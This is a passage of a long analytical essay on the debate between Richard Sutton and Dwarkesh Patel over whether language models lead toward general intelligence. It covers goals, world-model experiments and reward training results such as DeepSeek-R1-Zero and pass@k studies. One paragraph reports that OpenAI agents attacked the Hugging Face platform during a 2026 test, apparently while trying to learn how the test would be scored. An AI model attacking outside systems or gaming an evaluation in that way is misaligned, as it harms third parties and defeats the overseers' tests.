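StarCraft also has exact rules, a simulator and a clear win, yet human data made a large difference there, so these three conditions are not enough on their own. The learner must also be able to find useful behaviour by trial and error. This was very unlikely with Minecraft's ordinary controls, and OpenAI solved the problem by using videos to show its agent what people do. For DreamerV3, easier controls and a better learning method made useful behaviour easier to find. This supports Sutton in one respect, because a task that looked impossible to learn from scratch in 2022 was possible in 2023 with a more general algorithm, although in an easier version.

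Go also differs from language in that everything about good play follows, at least in principle, from the rules. Human games were a shortcut to knowledge that a program could find for itself. In chess, AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most common human openings through self-play. But no set of rules implies that Paris is the capital of France. An agent can learn this only from people, their writing or some other trace of human life, not by playing against itself. Sutton could reply that asking people and reading signs are also forms of experience, but an agent that learned this way would still depend on human knowledge.

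### Whether researchers get locked in

DeepMind's Go programs fit Sutton's claim about programs better than his claim about people. AlphaGo lost to a program that used no human games, as he would have predicted. But DeepMind built that program itself, within two years of AlphaGo's victory over Lee, and many of the same researchers worked on both. Hafner's work is also evidence against lock-in, since he switched from using no human data to using human recordings when the problem changed.

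Two research groups are too few to outweigh the longer history of chess and speech recognition in Sutton's 2019 essay. They also had little to lose by changing their methods. A group that works on a board game can discard its training data and start again within months. A company that has built its products, computing centres and staff around language models would have to abandon much more, so lock-in may be a greater danger there than at DeepMind. That is only a prediction about companies, however. Later in the interview, Sutton described the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70, which fits poorly with using it to warn people off language models.

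Go is a good example of starting from human knowledge being "bad" in the sense that someone eventually builds a better system without it, but it doesn't show that the human start wasted effort or delayed the better system. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion, and it showed that neural networks and tree search could work together in a game where earlier methods had struggled. Nobody knows whether AlphaGo Zero would have come sooner if DeepMind had ignored human games from the beginning.

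### Human text as fossil fuel

For his broader answer, Patel borrows a comparison from a talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuels. Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that fossil fuels, though finite, were not a dead end for civilisation, because people needed a cheap and plentiful source of energy to get from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants. He thinks human text could play the same part in AI. He expects that a method which starts with no knowledge will probably outperform the best systems trained on human data one day, but he doesn't think this makes human data useless for building the first machines with general intelligence.

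The comparison is a good reply to an inference that Sutton's critics often attribute to him, that the approach leads nowhere because the supply of human data will run out. A finite resource can help produce its own replacement. The comparison is less useful for deciding what researchers should do next, because an earlier system can help a later one either through what its developers learn or through its trained network. DeepMind learned how to build Go programs from AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero's network started from random weights and used none of AlphaGo's human games. Patel expects the second, stronger kind of help for language models, with developers keeping the pretrained network and training it further on experience, because reinforcement learning from scratch could not have produced today's successes in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's Minecraft agent is a closer precedent than AlphaGo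 Zero, since its reinforcement learning started from a network trained on human video and got almost nowhere without it.

Sutton could accept that language models were a useful stage in the first sense and still advise researchers to build the next system from scratch. Patel's argument holds only if they were useful in the second sense. The Minecraft results show that starting from human data can be necessary for a given algorithm and set of controls, but DreamerV3 shows how quickly changing either one can remove that need.

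The comparison also partly supports Sutton. Economies built around coal and oil have been slow to give them up, even where alternatives exist, because power stations, vehicles and jobs depend on them. This is the kind of lock-in he described, and it happened with resources that had made the next stage possible.

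## Whether predicting the next word gives a goal or a model of the world

Patel's plan to keep the pretrained network and train it further on experience makes sense only if pretraining leaves something in the network that experience can build on. Sutton thinks a system that only predicts the next token lacks two essentials, a goal and a model of what will happen if it acts. The dispute over goals is largely about what the word means. Whether such a system has a world model is easier to test, because researchers can train small networks on sequences whose rules they know and then look for those rules in the trained networks.

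### Two accounts of what a goal is

John McCarthy's definition of intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) refers to the ability to achieve goals "in the world". Sutton left out those three words when he quoted the definition to Patel. They would have supported his argument that next-token prediction isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world.

In other respects McCarthy was more permissive than Sutton. He wrote that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees, so whether a particular machine is intelligent has no yes-or-no answer. He would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performed impressively using only mechanisms that researchers already understood. He thought a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one, but that a machine that passed the Turing test should certainly count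 as intelligent. In that test, a machine exchanges typed messages with a knowledgeable judge and tries to pass as human. Sutton (2023), by contrast, wrote in the abstract of a talk at Stanford University that intelligence is "not the ability to mimic people".

Sutton has given two accounts of what a goal is. He more often equates goals with reward. He wrote in the Stanford abstract that goals are well formulated as "maximizing an externally received number", and he said much the same in an interview published by AIhub. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as knowledge and perception, serve to maximise reward.

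The other account makes a goal depend partly on the observer. In a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he answered that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. According to mkschleg, in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton used the same idea in a 2020 paper to complete McCarthy's definition, describing a goal-achieving system as one that people can understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

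A thermostat has no goal on the first account, because it receives no reward, but on the second account it has one for anybody who lives with it. Sutton rejected next-token prediction as a goal without relying on either account. He said that a goal must involve influence over what happens.

### Whether accurate prediction can be a goal

Patel agreed that next-token prediction is not a goal about the external world, but Sutton did not consider it a substantive goal at all. He said one can't attribute a goal to a system that is "just sitting there predicting" and being happy with its own accuracy.

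If a goal is something that a system can bring closer by acting, Sutton is right that pretraining gives the network no goal. The network can't choose what it sees, because the training program decides what text comes next regardless of the network's output. Accurate prediction can still be a goal in this sense for a system that can act to improve its predictions. A weather forecaster can't change the weather, for example, but can launch a balloon where measurements are sparse. Sutton himself thinks an agent's reward should include something for understanding its environment better, and an agent with that reward can go and look at whatever it doesn't yet understand.

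### Imitation as reinforcement learning one token at a time

Patel later made a bolder claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that imitation learning is just RL with a very short horizon. In his account, each episode lasts one token, and the model guesses the next token and receives a reward in proportion to how well it predicted the actual one. The algebra supports much of his claim.

Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct token. Suppose the network picks a token at random according to its probabilities, and receives a reward $R$ of 1 if the token matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. It will be right a fraction $p$ of the time, so its expected reward is simply $p$. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, written $\theta$, in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. That direction is the gradient:

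$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

The second step uses the rule that the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. Pretraining raises $\log p$, so its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log p$. For any single token, both methods therefore push the weights in the same direction, but the reinforcement learner's push is only $p$ times as large.

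This factor makes a large difference in practice. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the reinforcement learner's push is a fifth as large. If the probability is 0.001, as it might be for an unusual name, the push is a thousandth as large. A learner that had to guess would then be right about once in a thousand attempts, and in this simple version it would learn nothing from the rest. Pretraining avoids the problem because the text supplies the correct answer every time. Similarly, OpenAI's Minecraft agent needed human videos because random key presses almost never earned a reward.

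The two methods also reach different results where the next token is uncertain. Suppose that a certain phrase is followed by "heads" in 60% of texts and by "tails" in 40%, and let $q$ be the probability that the network gives to "heads". The expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is greatest when $q$ is 1, so the reinforcement learner ends up always choosing "heads". Pretraining maximises $0.6 \log q + 0.4 \log(1 - q)$ instead, which is greatest when $q$ is 0.6. It reproduces the proportions in the text, including the less common choices.

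Patel could avoid this difference by making the reward equal to $\log p$, which fits his phrase about how well the model predicted. The gradient is then exactly the same as in pretraining. However, this version no longer involves trial and error, because the network never has to produce a single guess and the training program can calculate directly how each weight affects the score.

The likeness ends once the token is over. In reinforcement learning generally, the learner's action $a_t$ helps determine its next situation:

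$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In pretraining, the network's guess doesn't affect any of the text that follows. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network guesses "Lyon", the training program still adds "Paris" to the input. There is therefore nothing to plan for, and a value function that predicts long-run reward would have no use.

This is what Sutton meant when he said that predicting tokens doesn't influence them, so Patel's comparison doesn't answer his argument about goals. It does support the point Patel used it to make, that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary. Both adjust the same probabilities by closely related rules, so a developer can start with imitation and switch to rewards without rebuilding the network.

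### Whether reward training supplies a goal

When a model generates text, each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so its outputs affect what comes later. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, early choices in an attempt therefore help or hinder later ones, and a program outside the model checks the attempt and assigns the reward. That reward is the "externally received number" that Sutton used to define goals in 2023.

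Sutton conceded much of this in the interview. When Patel brought up models trained to solve difficult mathematics problems, Sutton distinguished mathematics, which he compared to standard planning, from the empirical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. He said that in mathematics such a system can have the goal of finding a proof and is "in some way given that goal". A model trained this way could therefore have a goal even if it hasn't learned the consequences of actions in the empirical world.

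On Sutton's account, reward always comes from outside the learner, so it makes no difference if people chose the goal and the model merely serves it. Evolution gave squirrels their interest in nuts, and a servant can pursue an employer's aims intelligently.

A harder objection is that the rewards usually stop when the developer deploys the model, so a deployed model no longer has a goal if a goal requires a continuing stream of reward. But the same would be true of AlphaZero, which played Stockfish after its training had finished. Sutton told Patel that he admired AlphaZero's chess because it is "content and patient" in giving up pieces for a better position. This describes the program as trying to win, and the description remains useful whether or not the program is still learning. A coding model that keeps revising a program until its tests pass has a goal in the same sense, by the observer's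 standard in Sutton's earlier writing.

The observer's standard is harder to apply to a network that has only been through pretraining. Given the first half of a letter from a man who wants to borrow money, the network will probably continue with more reasons to lend it to him, and a reader can predict this from the man's aim. But given the first half of a letter refusing the loan, the network is just as likely to continue the refusal. The aims belong to whichever writer the network is imitating, and the network doesn't tend to produce any particular outcome across different inputs. So "no goal" fairly describes the pretrained network, but it is a poor description of the same network after a lot of reward training.

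In his commentary on the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Sutton's claims about goals and intelligence more broadly. He accused Sutton of a form of essentialism, in which someone argues that LLMs can never do one thing because they lack another that is supposedly essential to it. He said people keep making this argument even after others point to an LLM doing the first thing, and often the second as well. He found the claim that LLMs have no goals absurd, and thought Sutton was using words in ways that match neither their definitions nor common usage. He also took Sutton to be saying that feedback from digital systems doesn't count. Still, he thought it was a reasonable hypothesis that a different architecture that learned continually from interaction with the real world might be better.

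Sutton replied that Mowshowitz had misinterpreted him, and he had indeed been less absolute about mathematics than Mowshowitz accused him of being. He also could not consistently dismiss digital feedback, since AlphaZero and TD-Gammon, two of the programs he most admires, got all of their feedback from a computer. The accusation is fairer against his general statements. He often moves from a fact about the pretrained network to a conclusion about the reward-trained system that people use, and the term "large language models" covers both.

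METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It concluded that the agents seemed to be aiming mainly to understand how the test would be scored. That aim is a better starting point for predicting such behaviour than the statistics of human writing. But the agents had been through reward training as well as pretraining, so the incident is not evidence that pretraining alone produces goals.

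### The surprise test

Patel said that a system would have to build a world model to reproduce trillions of tokens of internet text, and that LLMs have the best world models made so far. Sutton replied that the people LLMs mimic are the ones who have a model of the world. The transition model he has in mind covers more than physics, and his example was the knowledge of travel that had brought Patel from California to Edmonton for the recording.

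A transition model estimates $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of a new situation $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A language model estimates $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of the next token given the tokens so far. The second formula has no terms for actions or their consequences, although the tokens may describe them.

Sutton's test for a real prediction is whether the system will be surprised, and therefore change, if the outcome differs from what it predicted. Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't exactly this kind of predicting and updating. In pretraining it is, since the weights generally change more when the network gave the real token a low probability. Sutton answered by repeating his distinction between what the model should say and how the world responds.

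This is true of the words an assistant writes, but not of everything in the pretraining data. A transcript of a conversation also contains the other person's reply, and a saved computer session contains the result of each command. The network is trained to predict these tokens too, so it learns to predict some consequences of actions. But it learns them from a record of other people's actions, and can't try a different command to see what would happen.

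Patel also answered that models already adjust to surprise within their current input. He described a model that starts on a mathematics problem, identifies its approach as wrong and tries another. Sutton repeated that LLMs don't change in response to what happens. A coding agent would be a better example for Patel's case, because the model he described is reacting to its own writing, while a coding agent can react to something outside itself. If it runs a program and gets an unexpected error message, it can rewrite the program and change its behaviour for the rest of the task, even though its weights stay fixed.

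Sutton's test therefore requires a system both to predict the consequences of an action and to permanently revise its predictions when they fail. A system can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. A sailor can use a printed tide table to predict quite accurately when the harbour will be deep enough, even though an unexpected tide will never change the table. DreamerV3's learned model of Minecraft would still predict what follows an action if its training stopped. A system that can't revise its knowledge is seriously limited, but it may still have knowledge of the world.

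Sutton worried about unchecked knowledge long before LLMs existed. In an earlier essay, he complained that AI systems almost never allow for actions with uncertain outcomes, and that their builders assume somebody will enter the right model of each action by hand. He gave everyday examples, such as whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes her a bagel. A language model can output the generalization that people are often in their offices in the morning, but it has no way to check whether Leslie is in hers today unless someone reports back to it.

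Patel thinks the term "world model" has become a distraction. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he granted that developers don't specifically train LLMs to model how their actions will affect the world. But he uses LLMs to learn about subjects from biology to history, and he thinks they could not teach so flexibly without a deep representation of the world. He argued that people who refuse to call this a world model are defining the term by the process that is supposed to produce one instead of by what it allows a system to do. He also thinks it doesn't much matter whether people call it a world model or a model of humans, as long as it helps the system start learning from ground truth.

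But good answers are weaker evidence than Patel suggests. McCarthy described MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial blood infections. Within its limits, MYCIN did better than medical students or practising doctors, yet it had no concept of a patient, of death, or of events happening in time. The experts its engineers consulted knew about patients and death, but the engineers forced that knowledge into the program's fixed categories. Sutton suspects that something similar is true of LLMs, and a conversation with one can't settle the question. Researchers have to examine how a network arrives at its answers, or test it in situations unlike those in its training data.

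### Othello boards, taxi routes and orbits

Sutton told Patel that LLMs are not a good way to do science, because nobody knows exactly what information they have already received. Several experiments avoid this problem by training a much smaller network on data that the researchers generate or select.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, with one token for each square, and included neither the board nor the rules. After training on about 20 million games in which a program had chosen legal moves at random, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

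Li and colleagues trained probes to test whether the network was keeping track of the board. A probe is a small separate network that uses the main network's internal activity to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so they also changed the internal activity to represent a board with one disc altered. The predicted moves then changed to match the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it.

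This result counts against Sutton's sharp distinction between mimicking people and modelling the world they act in. The network's only task was to predict moves, and it learned to represent the board because the board determines which moves are legal. It also had no skilled player to copy, since the moves were random. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and 20 million games cover it thoroughly. Human writing covers the real world much less evenly, and includes mistakes, fiction and lies.

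*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map reconstructed from those directions included streets that don't exist, some of them passing over other streets. When only 1% of streets were closed to force detours, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

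The detours are close to the kind of surprise that Sutton has in mind. A driver with an accurate map can find another route, but a network that has learned which turn usually follows which has much less information for finding one. Networks trained on random journeys had more accurate maps than those trained on efficient routes. An efficient route shows only the streets a good driver would use, whereas a random one also shows where a wrong turn leads. This supports Sutton's complaint that demonstrations leave out the consequences of actions the demonstrator didn't take. It also suggests a remedy he didn't propose, which is to train on recordings that include wrong turns, since these networks learned from recorded journeys without exploring the city.

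Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of world model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network to predict the movements of planets in simulated solar systems. All of the orbits followed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted new orbits almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. If it had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. But the forces it predicted were badly wrong. When the researchers used a program to find the formula that best described those forces, the results made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned a collection of shortcuts that were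 good enough for continuing an orbit.

Johannes Kepler could also describe the orbits of the planets accurately without knowing the law of gravity, which Isaac Newton published decades later. Unlike Kepler's descriptions of orbits, Newton's law also applies to falling apples, tides and spacecraft. The experiment shows that a network can predict extremely well without learning the most general explanation of what it predicts.

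This result doesn't support Sutton's whole argument. The network was predicting what would actually happen to the planets, with no human writer to imitate. It had the kind of ground truth that Sutton says language models lack, and it still didn't find the law. Replacing human text with observations of the world would not solve this problem by itself.

The result fits better with another of Sutton's complaints. He told Patel that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, will find a solution to the problems it is trained on. He said that if there are several solutions, nothing in the method favours the one that will generalise well to new problems. This criticism applies equally to a reinforcement learner that trains its transition model by gradient descent. Such an agent may have an advantage because it could act to find out where its shortcuts fail. The network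 in the orbit experiment couldn't act, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

### Relativity from the text of 1900

While putting Sutton's case as strongly as he could on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that an LLM trained on the data available in 1900 would not be able to come up with relativity. He meant that a model of what people would say next has to rely on concepts that people already have. He offered this as an illustration, without experimental evidence.

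The example is appealing because it addresses a problem Sutton raised, that we don't know what was in a model's training data. A current LLM can explain relativity, but it was trained on many explanations of it. A model trained on nothing written after 1900 would have to discover relativity for itself.

Much of the material was available by then. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked in 1887 for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and had found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had separately suggested that moving objects become shorter along their direction of travel, by the factor

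$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the object and $c$ is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the factor is 0.8, so a metre rule would measure 80 centimetres. In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same factor from two principles: that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that everyone measures the same speed of light. He no longer needed the ether. A model trained on the text of 1900 could thus have read about the puzzling result and even the formula, but not the explanation that made sense of them.

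If a model found that explanation, that would be strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only recombine human concepts. Failure would be much weaker evidence for that view, because nearly every physicist alive in 1900 also failed to discover relativity, despite having goals, a body and a lifetime of experience. The model might also fail because it was weaker than today's models, since far less text survives from before 1900 than developers now use for training.

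The test is also hard to run fairly. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, and a later edition may carry the original date. Even a few such pages could reveal the answer. The questioner can also reveal it by accident, since a prompt that asks whether time might pass differently for two observers already contains much of the discovery.

Smaller discoveries would be a more informative test than relativity. Researchers could ask the model to predict the results of experiments first done after 1900, such as Walter Kaufmann's measurements from 1901 onwards, which indicated that electrons become harder to deflect as they approach the speed of light. They could then compare its success rate with that of physicists at the time, many of whom published their expectations. This test would also be closer to Sutton's standard for a world model, because the model would have to predict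 what would happen, and the experiment would show whether it was right.

Relativity is an awkward example for Sutton's side because Einstein did no new experiments for his 1905 paper. He worked from published results and from thought experiments, such as imagining what he would see if he chased a beam of light. Sutton could reply that Einstein's imagination depended on years of moving around and watching other things move. That experience no doubt helped him, but Sutton and Patel disagree about whether a system could get enough of the same knowledge from other people's descriptions.

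## The mathematics olympiad and reward training on top of a language model

Patel's main counterexample in the interview was that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He asked why developers couldn't extend the same training to other subjects. He described this training as reinforcement learning on top of a language model, a combination that Sutton thinks starts in the wrong place.

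The olympiad is an annual competition in which teams of six school students try to solve six very hard problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and about 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of its result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). A version of Google's Gemini solved five of the problems and scored 35 points out of 42. OpenAI's model got the same score and also failed only on the sixth problem, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time.

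Google had scored 28 points the year before, enough for silver, with a system that needed the problems in a formal language. The technology site Maginative reports that the 2025 model worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit, and that it followed several possible solutions in parallel. TechBriefly (2025) adds that Google trained it with a new kind of reinforcement learning. The scores alone don't show how much of the success came from that training and how much from the earlier training on human text.

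### Why the pretrained network matters

Suppose a network chooses each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The chance that it writes one particular line of ten tokens is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10} = 10^{-50}$$

and a proof can run to thousands of tokens. Many different proofs of a theorem may be correct, but together they are still a tiny share of all the possible strings. A learner that starts this way will almost never finish a proof, so it will get no reward and have nothing to learn from. OpenAI's Minecraft agent had the same trouble with random key presses.

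A pretrained network doesn't have to be good at mathematics to avoid this problem. If it solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Training then makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely, so the next success comes sooner. This is what Patel's claim that imitation provides a good prior means in practice. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the olympiad a "ground truth" exam that models could pass only because they had this prior.

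Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, agree that there are so many possible responses that learning from scratch is nearly impossible. Starting from a pretrained network makes reward reachable, but they argue that it may also keep the learner from finding anything very new. An attempt that departs far from what pretraining made likely will usually be nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the network back towards the kinds of reasoning it already had.

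### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published much more about how it trained a mathematical model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without the usual fine-tuning on human demonstrations. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, a reason Sutton could also have given.

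The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program gave a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Leaving the second reward aside, an attempt with reward $r_i$ then received an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the others. If one attempt succeeds and 15 fail, the success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the average and the question teaches the model nothing. At a success rate of 1%, that happens 85% of the time.

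Training lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million attempts in total. DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the single-attempt score as 71.0%, and that figure still circulates.

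During training, the model wrote longer and longer solutions and began to check its own work. DeepSeek highlights an "aha moment", when an intermediate version stopped in the middle of some algebra, wrote "wait", and started again. However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's pretrained network already did this before any reinforcement learning. Reward training only made the habit more common and more useful.

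The word "zero" is misleading if it suggests AlphaGo Zero, whose network started from random weights. DeepSeek pretrained its network on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this text taught the network to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. The method also failed on the first two networks DeepSeek tried, which had 7 billion and 16 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in the network it eventually used. The smaller networks' answers grew longer and more repetitive, but not much more accurate.

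DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that had helped AlphaZero learn without human games, but couldn't get it to improve the model repeatedly. A partly written solution has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and it was hard to train a value function to judge one.

After R1-Zero, DeepSeek made a more readable model by training it to imitate a few thousand conversational demonstrations before reinforcement learning. The first version followed instructions much better, but its AIME score was only 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of demonstrations. Several stages later, the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. The first version's low score resembles the harm Sutton expects from human data, but the harm did not last.

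In the other experiment, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight network with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. The same network scored 72.6% when trained instead to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and its related models. Imitation worked much better here, though the solutions came from a system that had itself learned by trial and error.

### Whether reward training adds ability

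A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% looks like a new ability, but it could also mean that the model now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the pretrained network solves one in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%. After reward training, it solves them in 90% and 0% of attempts, so its average score on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original network would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could solve only the first.

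Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Stage of training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
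| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also listed which of 30 AIME problems a similar model could solve before and after reward training. The pretrained network solved 23 at least once, and the reward-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but that current methods don't give them new ways to reason. Training a network to imitate a stronger model, by contrast, did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

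Allowing repeated attempts can exaggerate the original network's ability. A program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 64% chance of answering an AIME problem correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand, and found valid reasoning for most of those the pretrained network had solved. The programming results are even more convincing, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

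Work from 2026 has challenged the conclusion more than the measurements. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. They trained a model with eight attempts per problem. If even one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated chance of a success in 256 attempts is

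$$1 - \left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1$$

Further training on such a problem can't improve this measure, but it keeps concentrating the model's output on a few solutions. On two fairly hard tests, quadrupling the length of training raised the average single-attempt score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Similarly, in the table above, most of the gain came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss came later.

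Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the pretrained network had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the network began solving some of them but stopped solving a larger number of other problems. The newly solved problems are evidence of new ability, but not conclusive evidence, because a network that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will still fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

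Their stronger evidence comes from training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. On difficult tests, this raised pass@256 above the pretrained network's. The model had no successes to copy, so it could learn only by making its failed attempts less probable. This too depends on pretraining, because the pretrained network can produce other plausible attempts. A network that chose tokens at random could rule out many wrong proofs without getting closer to a right one.

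However, the gains were small. A method built on this idea raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. On the other three tests, the method scored at most 0.4 percentage points higher than the original network. Chen and colleagues used only models with 7 billion weights, and Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion, so neither group showed what happens in the far larger models that compete at olympiads.

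According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems most at risk are those a network rarely solves. The network will often fail every attempt at such a problem in a small batch, and updates from other problems can meanwhile make it lose the rare solution. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the more sceptical view with evidence from inside the network. Reward training changed which outputs the model produced but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

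*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers a different explanation for the conflicting results. When a model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. When reinforcement learning was applied directly to the pretrained network, the model also solved more questions within 32 attempts (pass@32). But this can't fully explain the conflict, because Yue and colleagues also skipped the worked solutions in their mathematics experiments and still found a loss. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts, and a gain at 32 attempts can turn into a loss at several hundred.

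Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, come closest to testing Sutton's warning that a human starting point holds a learner back. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from uneven data, then continued with reinforcement learning. In their main setting, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. The pretrained network tended to lose coverage during reinforcement learning, whereas a network that started from random weights did not. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network later took to learn the rare digits.

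Early training clearly interfered with later learning in that experiment. But a network that guesses digits at random is right one time in ten, so it gets plenty of reward from the beginning. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reason for pretraining a language model, which would earn no reward if it produced text at random.

Nguyen and colleagues use the result to reconcile the two sides. They think training on hard problems extends what a language model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. In a subject the model knows well, the forgetting can outweigh the gain. The model has less to forget in unfamiliar subjects, which would explain why other researchers have seen abilities grow with longer training on unfamiliar puzzles.

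Even on the sceptical reading, reward training is very useful in practice, because one right answer among 256 wrong ones is of little use without an answer key to identify it. But the source of the ability matters for Sutton's forecast. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what human text put in, its benefits will run out soon after the text does. The results of 2026 suggest that it can add something more, but not very much by the usual methods.

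### Mathematics and the empirical world

Sutton did not dispute the olympiad result, but answered Patel by distinguishing mathematics from the empirical world, which has to be learned. A system can work out the consequences of a step in a proof by itself, using definitions and rules, but it cannot calculate how a new colleague takes criticism. AlphaZero's games were like mathematics in this respect, since it had the exact rules.

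Programming falls somewhere in between. A computer follows exact rules, but a large program has so many parts that even its programmers often have to run it to find out what a change will do. DeepSeek's 2025 figures show a wider gap between its two models on mathematics and contest programming than on fixing real software. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were built from the same pretrained network, but only R1 went through large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 39.2% for V3, and its programming contest rating was 2029, against 1134. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, R1 fixed 49.2% and V3 fixed 42.0%.

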